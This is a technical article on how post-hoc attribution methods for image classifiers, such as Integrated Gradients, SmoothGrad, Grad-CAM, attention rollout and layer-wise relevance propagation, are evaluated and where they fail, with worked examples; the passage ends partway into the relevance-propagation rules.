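# Benchmarks and testbeds for post-hoc explanations of neural networks

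## What is tested when an explanation method is tested

A post-hoc explanation method explains the outputs of an already trained model without changing the model. For neural networks, most such methods return an attribution map, which gives each input feature a score for a single prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. For images, the map appears as a heatmap. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines a feature attribution method as any mapping that takes a model and an input with *d* features and returns *d* numbers. This definition does not require the numbers to be correct, and researchers have built benchmarks and testbeds to check whether they are.

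It is easy to find explanation methods that disagree. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are two popular methods that can score every pixel of a photograph by how much it mattered to the label a classifier gave. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied both to ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared how the two methods ranked the pixels in 1,449 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset and found a rank correlation of 0.001, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

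That number probably understates how similar the maps look, because a correlation over all pixels weights the order among thousands of background pixels as heavily as the order among the few bright ones. When the same researchers scored whole segments of each image, two other methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, had a correlation of 0.90 with each other. But both methods fit a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

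Practitioners have no settled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, 14 respondents reported encountering the problem at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and five described no way of resolving it.

### Why nobody can look up the right map

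Image datasets include labels and sometimes object outlines, but they can't record which pixels a particular network used, because that depends on the network's weights, which differ from one training run to the next. In *SmoothGrad*, which introduced the method of that name, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation, and they judged their maps by eye.

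The question "how much did this feature matter?" has several meanings, so it can have more than one answer even when every weight is available and anyone can compute the network's output for any input. Suppose a model's score is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The score changes three times as fast with *a* as with *b*, so *a* matters more if we measure sensitivity. But *b* matters more if we measure contribution, since it contributes 0.9 to the score and *a* contributes only 0.3.

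Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that differences in what the methods measure, more than differences in quality, cause much of the measured disagreement between them. They trained a network on simulated data in which one variable, with an average value of 2, added its own value to the outcome. Gradient methods gave that variable a score close to 1 on every input. Methods that measure contribution from zero should give it 2 on average, and methods that measure contribution relative to the variable's mean should give scores centred on 0, yet all three results are defensible.

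Some maps are plainly bad, though, and this is hard to show. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish between problems caused by altering the input, by a faulty model and by a faulty attribution method. If a map highlights a patch of sky, the method may be wrong, or the network may really use the sky.

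### Faithfulness and agreement with people

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper warns that confusing the two is dangerous because people will believe an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, which may be the worst case.

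The standard illustration comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its master's cues. Roughly a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC have a watermark in the lower left corner. A classifier had learned to identify horses by the watermark and failed without it, as *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts. The organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked the watermarks for many years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

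A faithful map for that classifier puts its highest scores in the corner, while a human annotator outlines the horse. Any test that rewards overlap with the outline will therefore rank the faithful map below one that covers the horse and hides the fault. The map and the outline can also differ when the classifier has no fault. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may be good evidence for the species.

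An intervention settles the watermark case, because the classifier failed when someone removed the watermark. Many tests of faithfulness generalise this step by removing the pixels that a map scores highly and recording how far the output falls. The removed pixels have to be replaced with something, usually called the fill value, which may be zeros, a blur or random noise. An image with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this out-of-distribution problem as an objection to such tests in 2017. An alternative is to build a known-answer testbed, a dataset or model whose maker knows in advance which features can or must influence the output.

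### The five choices in any test

Every test of an explanation method combines that method with a trained model, a dataset, a criterion and a set of smaller settings, and the score applies to the whole combination. The image experiment by Krishna and colleagues and the much larger benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) use quite different combinations.

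| Choice | Krishna and colleagues, image experiment | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | ResNet-18 | Eight networks, including ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B |
| Explanation method | Six | Thirteen |
| Dataset | 1,449 PASCAL VOC images | 1,000 ImageNet-S images, with object outlines |
| Criterion | Agreement between pairs of maps | Faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity, computing time |
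| Settings | Among others, 400 steps for Integrated Gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad | Among others, one target layer per network; absolute scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 |

Agreement between maps is a weak criterion, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. Four other criteria dominate the literature. Faithfulness is the only one directly about what the model used, and tests of it usually alter the input and compare the change in output with the scores. Localisation is how much of a map falls on a marked region, such as the object in a photograph or the defect in an X-ray of a weld. Robustness is how little the map changes under small changes of the input, though a map that stayed the same for every input would be perfectly robust and explain nothing. Complexity concerns how concentrated the scores are, on the view that a person can make more use of a map with a few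 strong regions than of one with high scores everywhere.

The settings of an explanation method are substantive choices. One is the target layer, where the method computes its explanation before enlarging it to the size of the input. Another is how to treat negative scores. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, but that the sign is informative on handwritten digits, which are always white, because a positive gradient is evidence for the class. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values throughout, so a pixel that counts strongly against a class scores as high as one that counts strongly for it.

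### The parts of a network

An architecture is the layout of a network's layers and connections, not the weights that training sets. Two kinds of architecture appear repeatedly in these tests.

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each grid produces one channel, called a feature map, whose positions correspond to places in the image. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, follows most convolutions. Deeper layers have more channels and coarser maps. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells each from an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

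Global average pooling then reduces each feature map to its mean, and position disappears. The classifier layer takes a weighted sum of those means for each class. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, the score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

This score is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to one:

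$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}}.$$

One setting is whether to explain the logit or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, since a class's probability can rise only because the scores of other classes fall.

Skip connections and normalisation layers also matter, mainly for methods that work backwards through the layers. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so information has two routes forward. A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard range. Batch normalisation, used in ResNet-50, relies on averages stored during training, so after training it is a fixed multiplication and shift. Layer normalisation, used in most transformers, recomputes its averages from each input.

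A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches for an image of the usual size. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds one extra token that corresponds to no patch, the CLS token. In self-attention, each token $i$ supplies a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all computed from its current vector, and its new content is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens:

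$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ form the attention matrix. After the last block the classifier layer takes the CLS token alone as its input. In ViT-B/16, then, the evidence in the patches reaches the prediction only through attention, where a ResNet would average over a grid.

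The Swin transformer falls between the two. It starts with smaller patches, of 4 × 4 pixels, and restricts attention to local windows, which it shifts from one layer to the next so that information can pass between windows. Between stages it merges neighbouring tokens, so its grid shrinks from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and then 7 × 7. It has no CLS token, and its classifier layer uses the average of the last grid, much as in ResNet-50.

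### Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues brought to deep image classifiers, rests on a local approximation. In a linear model the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel influences the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b$, whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels at $I_0$. The map takes the largest absolute derivative over the three colour channels $r$ of each pixel:

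$$M_{ij} = \max_{r} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijr}} \right|_{I_0}.$$

A single backward pass through the network is enough to compute it.

The gradient's weakness is that it measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input has zero saliency even though it is responsible for the entire output.

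Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients on the way to the input. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. For feature $i$ of input $x$ and model output $F$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the one-ReLU example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the path approximates the integral.

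Integrated Gradients attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each variable. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both answers are valid for their respective baselines. In images, because the attribution includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel identical to the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero even when the object is a black ball.

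Sundararajan and colleagues defended Integrated Gradients with axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have. They argued that it is the only method of its type that also treats interchangeable variables alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacement results, each with its own set of axioms. The axioms narrow the choice of methods, but a reader who rejects one of them has no reason to accept the method they single out. Taimeskhanov and Garreau find the usual axioms too restrictive and see no consensus on what a correct explanation is.

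SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, that gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the derivative for a single pixel can swing sharply between two images that no person could tell apart. They therefore average the gradient map $M_c$ over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

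They recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Here $M_c$ is the signed gradient, but many implementations average absolute values instead. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. In a random sample of 200 images, its authors found the maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, which is evidence of plausibility. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might faithfully show what the network does, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information.

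The formulas also account for part of the disagreement on ResNet-18. For the score 3*a* + *b*, SmoothGrad returns the weights, 3 and 1, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns the contributions, 0.3 and 0.9. It is unclear how much of the near-zero correlation comes from this difference, since Krishna and colleagues left the causes of disagreement to later work.

### The other families of methods

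Gradient methods work on any differentiable model, which includes almost every neural network but not random forests. Surrogate and masking methods need only the network's outputs. Surrogate methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, fit a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of one input and use that model's coefficients as the scores. Masking methods cover parts of the input and record how the output changes, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did in an early occlusion test on image classifiers.

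The remaining families depend on the network's internal structure. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards one layer at a time, so it needs a rule for every type of layer the score passes through. Attention methods, such as attention rollout, combine the attention matrices of successive layers, so they cannot be applied to a convolutional network, which has no such matrices. Class activation mapping methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, compute a weighted sum of a target layer's feature maps and enlarge it to the size of the image, so they need a layer whose activations still form a grid.

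## Which layers class activation maps and attention maps can use

Class activation mapping starts from a fact about networks that end the way ResNet-50 does, with global average pooling and one linear layer. The class score of such a network is already a sum over places in the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, made this visible by swapping the order of two sums. In the notation used above for the logit,

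$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Its values average to the logit, apart from the constant $b_c$, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The decomposition is exact for the cells of the last feature maps but not for pixels, because each cell depends on a wide patch of the image.

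VGG-16, an older convolutional network, has no such map. Its last convolutional stage is followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The first takes 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 activations, with separate weights for every position, and produces 4,096 numbers. These pass through a ReLU, a second layer of 4,096 units and another ReLU before the third layer computes the class scores. No single weight $w^c_k$ connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. The effect of a feature depends on where it appears and on which intermediate units are active.

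Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced everything after the last convolution with a new 1,024-channel convolutional layer, global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the network further on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. The share of validation images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. The increase was larger for AlexNet, an older network, whose error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent and fell to 44.9 per cent only after they added two more convolutional layers.

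Rebuilding VGG lowers its accuracy only modestly, but the map describes the rebuilt network. Someone who wants to know why the original VGG-16 misclassified a photograph gets an explanation of a different model, which may not make the same mistake.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for rebuilding by replacing the missing weight with a gradient. For each feature map of the target layer they average the derivative of the logit over all positions, use the average as the weight of that map, and discard negative values at the end:

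$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The method needs only a differentiable path from the target layer to the output, so it works on an unmodified VGG-16 and on networks that caption images or answer questions about them.

On a network that does end in pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the old map back. There the logit depends on $A^k_{ij}$ only through the term $w^c_k A^k_{ij}/Z$, so its derivative is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position. The average of a constant is the constant, hence $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$ and

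$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M^c).$$

Rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 removes the factor $1/Z$. The only remaining difference is the ReLU, since CAM keeps its negative values.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Take two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells and a class with weights 2 and −1 and no bias:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

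Both maps have a mean of 1, so the logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The CAM is

$$2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose four values average to 1, as they should. For Grad-CAM, the derivative is 2/4 = 0.5 in every cell of the first map and −0.25 in every cell of the second. The weighted sum is

$$0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.25 \\ -0.5 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the CAM divided by four. The ReLU sets the bottom row to zero, and rescaling turns the top row into 0.4 and 1.

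Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested it on ImageNet by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with a human-drawn box. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. This is a strong argument for using the ReLU to find objects, but a weaker one for its faithfulness, because evidence against a class is also part of what the model used.

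On VGG-16 the derivative differs from cell to cell, so averaging it loses information. Suppose the fully connected layers increase the score for a feature in the left half of the image and reduce it equally for the same feature in the right half. The derivatives are then +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the feature map contributes nothing to the heatmap even though the score depends heavily on it. The variant HiResCAM keeps such a feature because it multiplies each activation by its own derivative.

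pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the guide to a software library for these methods, describes the better-known variants in a line each. Grad-CAM++ brings second-order gradients into the weights. Score-CAM masks the image with each rescaled feature map and takes the weight from the change in the output. LayerCAM gives every position its own weight, the positive part of the gradient there, and works better than Grad-CAM in lower layers.

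### A grid that still matches the image

All these methods assume that position $(i,j)$ in the target layer carries information about the same place in the image. The 4,096 outputs of a fully connected layer have no positions, so they cannot be enlarged into a map of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its features are the most specific to object classes among those that still have a location. When they moved the target layer towards the input of VGG-16, the maps became steadily worse at highlighting a cat. Early feature maps respond to simple features such as edges, and one weight per map cannot separate the edges of the cat from those of a fence behind it.

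The usual target layers give quite different grids. The figures for VGG-16 come from Selvaraju and colleagues, and the layers for ResNet-50 and the two ViT models come from pytorch-grad-cam. The Swin-Tiny setup follows *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026), which used images of only 64 × 64 pixels.

| Network | Input width | Usual target layer | Grid | Width of a cell | Share of the image in one cell |
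|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 224 pixels | Last convolution | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 224 pixels | Last block of the last stage | 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 pixels | First normalisation layer of the last block | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 pixels | First normalisation layer of the last block | 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 2% |
| Swin-Tiny | 64 pixels | Last stage | 2 × 2 | 32 pixels | 25% |

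The usual choice of layer varies somewhat. For VGG, pytorch-grad-cam suggests the last layer of the convolutional part, a pooling layer with a 7 × 7 grid. Two papers that both report Grad-CAM on VGG-16 may therefore have used maps that differ fourfold in the number of cells (7 × 7 and 14 × 14).

Enlarging a grid adds no information. Suppose ResNet-50 recognises an object of 10 × 10 pixels, and the map has a score of 1 in the cell that contains the object and 0 elsewhere. Bilinear interpolation, the common way to enlarge a map, spreads this score over 64 × 64 pixels, about forty times the area of the object. The part of the heatmap above half its maximum covers roughly 630 pixels, against 100 for the object. The peak is always at the centre of the cell, even when the object is not, so it can miss the object entirely. On a 14 × 14 grid, the score spreads over 32 × 32 pixels and the part above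 half the maximum covers about 160, which is still more than the object.

Experiments also suggest that a map's resolution affects how well it locates objects. GoogLeNet ends in pooling and one linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues could read a 7 × 7 map from it without changing the network. They removed its last layers and retrained it to get a 14 × 14 map instead. Its classification error rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent, but its error in locating the object fell from 60.1 to 56.4 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for outlining objects and missed some very thin bicycles, which they tentatively attributed to the maps' 14 × 14 resolution.

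The 2 × 2 grid is an extreme case, with one cell for each quarter of the image. Jia and colleagues studied wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc failed. The defects include rings and scratches, and no weighting of feature maps this coarse can trace a ring. Jia and colleagues' ResNet-18 produced almost the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a 64 × 64 pixel image to a 2 × 2 grid, which could explain why the blob is shaped like a quadrant, but not why it appears in the same quadrant for every class.

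Even on a fine grid, each cell corresponds only approximately to a place in the image. In a convolutional network, a cell in a deep layer depends on pixels well outside its own square. In a vision transformer, every patch can draw on every other from the first block onwards, so by the last block a token may hold much information about distant parts of the image. But skip connections carry each patch's content forward in the same position, which is the main reason to expect the grid to still match the image.

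Some data, such as point clouds, have no grid. A point cloud is an unordered list of points on the surface of an object. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that covers images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds. LATEC applies Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM to the images and to the scans, whose grid is three-dimensional, but marks all three methods as not applicable to point clouds. PointNet, one of the networks in the benchmark, computes features for each point before it pools them, so a point-by-point version of CAM is conceivable, but it would have no coarse grid to enlarge.

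### Where the gradient stops in a vision transformer

A vision transformer's layers store its grid as a list. For a 224-pixel input, the list in ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. The same library's tutorial, *vision transformers*, converts the list back to a grid by dropping the CLS token, arranging the remaining 196 tokens in 14 rows of 14, and treating the 768 numbers as channels. The result has the same form as a stack of feature maps, so the Grad-CAM formula applies to it unchanged.

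The choice of layer needs more care than in a convolutional network. Let $x_0$ be the CLS token and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the patch tokens as they enter the last block. The block first lets the tokens exchange information through attention and then puts each of them separately through a small network, the MLP:

$$u_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_0), \dots, \mathrm{LN}(x_n)\big), \qquad y_i = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(u_i)\big),$$

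where LN is layer normalisation, which also treats each token separately. The classifier reads $y_0$ alone. Working backwards from there:

1. The logit does not depend on $y_1, \dots, y_n$, so its derivative with respect to every patch token at the output of the block is exactly zero.
2. The output $y_0$ depends on $u_0$ but on no other $u_i$, so the derivatives are still zero between the attention step and the MLP.
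3. The vector $u_0$ depends on all the normalised inputs, through their keys and values. Here the patches receive a gradient for the first time.

Grad-CAM at the output of the last block therefore returns zero in every cell, for every image and class. The tutorial recommends using a layer before the last attention step, such as the block's first normalisation layer, $\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$ in the formula. The gradients are also zero during training, so Cheng et al. (2025) describe the other tokens of the last layer as untrained, and there is little reason to trust these tokens even in a method that needs no gradients.

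Swin's classifier averages the final tokens, so every cell receives a gradient. The output of its last normalisation layer also meets the condition for the original CAM, because only an average and one linear layer follow it.

A figure in the wafer study shows an empty Grad-CAM panel for ViT-Tiny, a small transformer with a CLS token, and the caption calls the blank "expected for a non-CNN architecture". That cannot be the reason, because Swin-Tiny is not a convolutional network either and did yield Grad-CAM maps in the same study. The supplement lists the target for ViT-Tiny as the last encoder layer. If this means the output of that layer, which the blank panel suggests, then the gradient was zero at every patch and the map had to be empty. Jia and colleagues checked for vanishing gradients, but the target layers they list in that check belong to the two convolutional networks.

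An empty map also explains a result in the supplement. Jia and colleagues removed pixels in the order of their scores and averaged the model's confidence along the way, so a lower figure means a better map. On ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM got 0.492 and a random order got 0.480. A map with the same score everywhere doesn't rank the pixels, so they are removed in an arbitrary order and the result should be close to that of a random one. The paper takes the 0.492 as evidence that gradient methods are far removed from how a transformer decides, and attributes about 42 per cent of the advantage of its attention-based maps to this gap. If the map was blank, that share measures how far attention in the last layer beats an arbitrary order. A comparison with a working Grad-CAM is still needed, and moving the target to the first normalisation layer of the last block would be enough to make it possible.

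### Maps that the ReLU empties

Blank maps also occur in convolutional networks with healthy gradients. Suppose a second class in the worked example has weights of −1 and −1 on the two feature maps and a bias of 4. Its logit is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, higher than the first class's 1, so the network predicts it. The class wins because of its bias, but its weighted sum of the feature maps is negative in all four cells, so the ReLU sets the whole map to zero.

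One might take such a blank as a finding, namely that no part of the image supported the prediction. But softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding 2 to all four weights in the example raises both logits by the same amount on any image, and on this one from 1 and 2 to 5 and 6. No probability changes. The second class now has the weights 1 and 1, however, and its CAM is

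$$A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a clear peak in the top right corner. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image can thus produce an empty map and a full one.

Jia and colleagues found all-zero maps in practice, mostly when DenseNet121, one of their convolutional networks, classified a wafer as free of defects. The mechanism in the example may explain these maps, because the class is defined by the absence of something, but they did not trace the cause that far. They note that rescaling cannot recover a ranking from a map with almost no positive values. Blank maps also distort other measurements, such as stability scores. A blank map has zero similarity to any other map, so a handful of them gave DenseNet121 a wide spread of stability scores even though its median was the highest.

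### Attention rollout

Attention maps avoid gradients and feature maps altogether and ask how much of each patch could have reached the CLS token. The attention matrix of the last block gives only part of the answer, because the tokens it mixes are already mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixing back to the input. Let $\bar A^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over the parallel attention heads, with one row for each receiving token. Then

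$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat A^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, and the factors of one half keep each row summing to one. After the last layer, the CLS token's row of $R$ contains one score per patch. Arranging these scores in a grid gives the heatmap.

Two layers and three tokens are enough to see the effect. The tokens are CLS, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order. In the first layer, CLS attends to them with weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and both patches attend only to patch 2. In the second layer, CLS attends with weights (0.2, 0.8, 0). (Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, but zeros keep the sums short.) With the skip connections,

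$$\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{(2)}_{\mathrm{CLS}} = (0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0).$$

Multiplying the row by the matrix gives (0.36, 0.32, 0.32). The last layer alone would assign all the patch attention to patch 1, while rollout scores the two patches equally because half of what patch 1 passed on had come from patch 2. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes the same calculation as a sum over paths. Patch 2 contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 through CLS itself and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 through patch 1, for a total of 0.32.

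Rollout treats attention weights as shares of information, although the value vectors they multiply vary in size, and it leaves out the MLPs. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge these simplifications, and their results are mixed. On a six-layer text model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, they replaced one word at a time with a marker for unknown words and recorded the change in the output. Rollout scores from the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, against 0.29 for the raw attention weights. Rollout's correlation with input gradients was 0.54 on that model, but only 0.13 on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on the sentiment of film reviews. They also warn that in decoders, transformers whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones, rollout will favour the beginning of the input without a correction.

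The rollout formula has no term for the class, and the attention matrices are fixed before the classifier layer computes any score. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, rollout therefore gives the same map for either class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adds that rollout can rank a patch that lowers the predicted class's score as high as one that raises it, because it does not distinguish between the two. The maps also tend to be broad. *Explainability in AI-Based Applications* (Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on one ViT, and the regions that rollout marked often contained the more compact regions marked by another attention-based method.

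Later methods use gradients to make the maps class-specific again. Chefer and colleagues multiply matrices across layers, as rollout does, but replace each attention matrix with the entry-by-entry product of its relevance scores, computed in a layer-by-layer backward pass, and the gradient of the class score with respect to that attention matrix. LeGrad, by Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), takes the gradient of the output with respect to each layer's attention maps and combines the results over all layers.

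Rollout cannot be applied directly to Swin. Jia and colleagues point out that Swin has no CLS token, so the final matrix has no row to read the scores from, and that it uses windowed attention, so each matrix covers only one window of the image. Swin also merges tokens between stages. At 64 pixels it goes from 256 tokens to 64, then 16, then 4, and a 64 × 64 matrix cannot multiply a 256 × 256 one. One could fill in the missing entries with zeros, write each merging step as another matrix and average over the last four tokens, but each step would add an assumption about how information moves, and the result would need testing as a new method.

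## How layer-wise relevance propagation depends on the types of layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can in principle run on any network. It does not need a layer that still forms a grid, as class activation maps do, or attention matrices that multiply together, as attention rollout does. However, it needs a rule for every operation between the output and the input, and the map depends on which rules the user picks.

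LRP, introduced in 2015, treats the logit of one class as a fixed amount of "relevance" to share out. It divides this amount among the neurons that feed the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and so on down to the pixels. LRP aims to conserve relevance, so the total should be the same in every layer and the pixel scores should add up to the logit.

### One neuron under several rules

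Let neuron $j$ compute $y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and call $c_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ the contribution of input $i$. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions. A small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, which gives the ε-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{y_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(y_j)}\, R_j .$$

The other common rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Write $c^+$ for the positive part of a contribution and $c^-$ for the size of its negative part. The γ-rule gives extra weight to the positive part (for a neuron with $y_j > 0$; a mirrored version covers the rest), the z⁺-rule keeps only the positive part, and the αβ-rule shares out the two parts separately, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$:

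$$\text{γ:}\quad R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij} + \gamma c^+_{ij}}{y_j + \gamma \sum_k c^+_{kj}} R_j, \qquad \text{z⁺:}\quad R_i = \sum_j \frac{c^+_{ij}}{\sum_k c^+_{kj}} R_j,$$

$$\text{αβ:}\quad R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{c^+_{ij}}{\sum_k c^+_{kj}} - \beta \frac{c^-_{ij}}{\sum_k c^-_{kj}} \right) R_j .$$

For example, a neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias has contributions of 3 and −2, so its output is 1. If its relevance is also 1, the rules divide that relevance between the inputs as follows.

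| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (ε = 0) | 3 | −2 |
| γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 0 |

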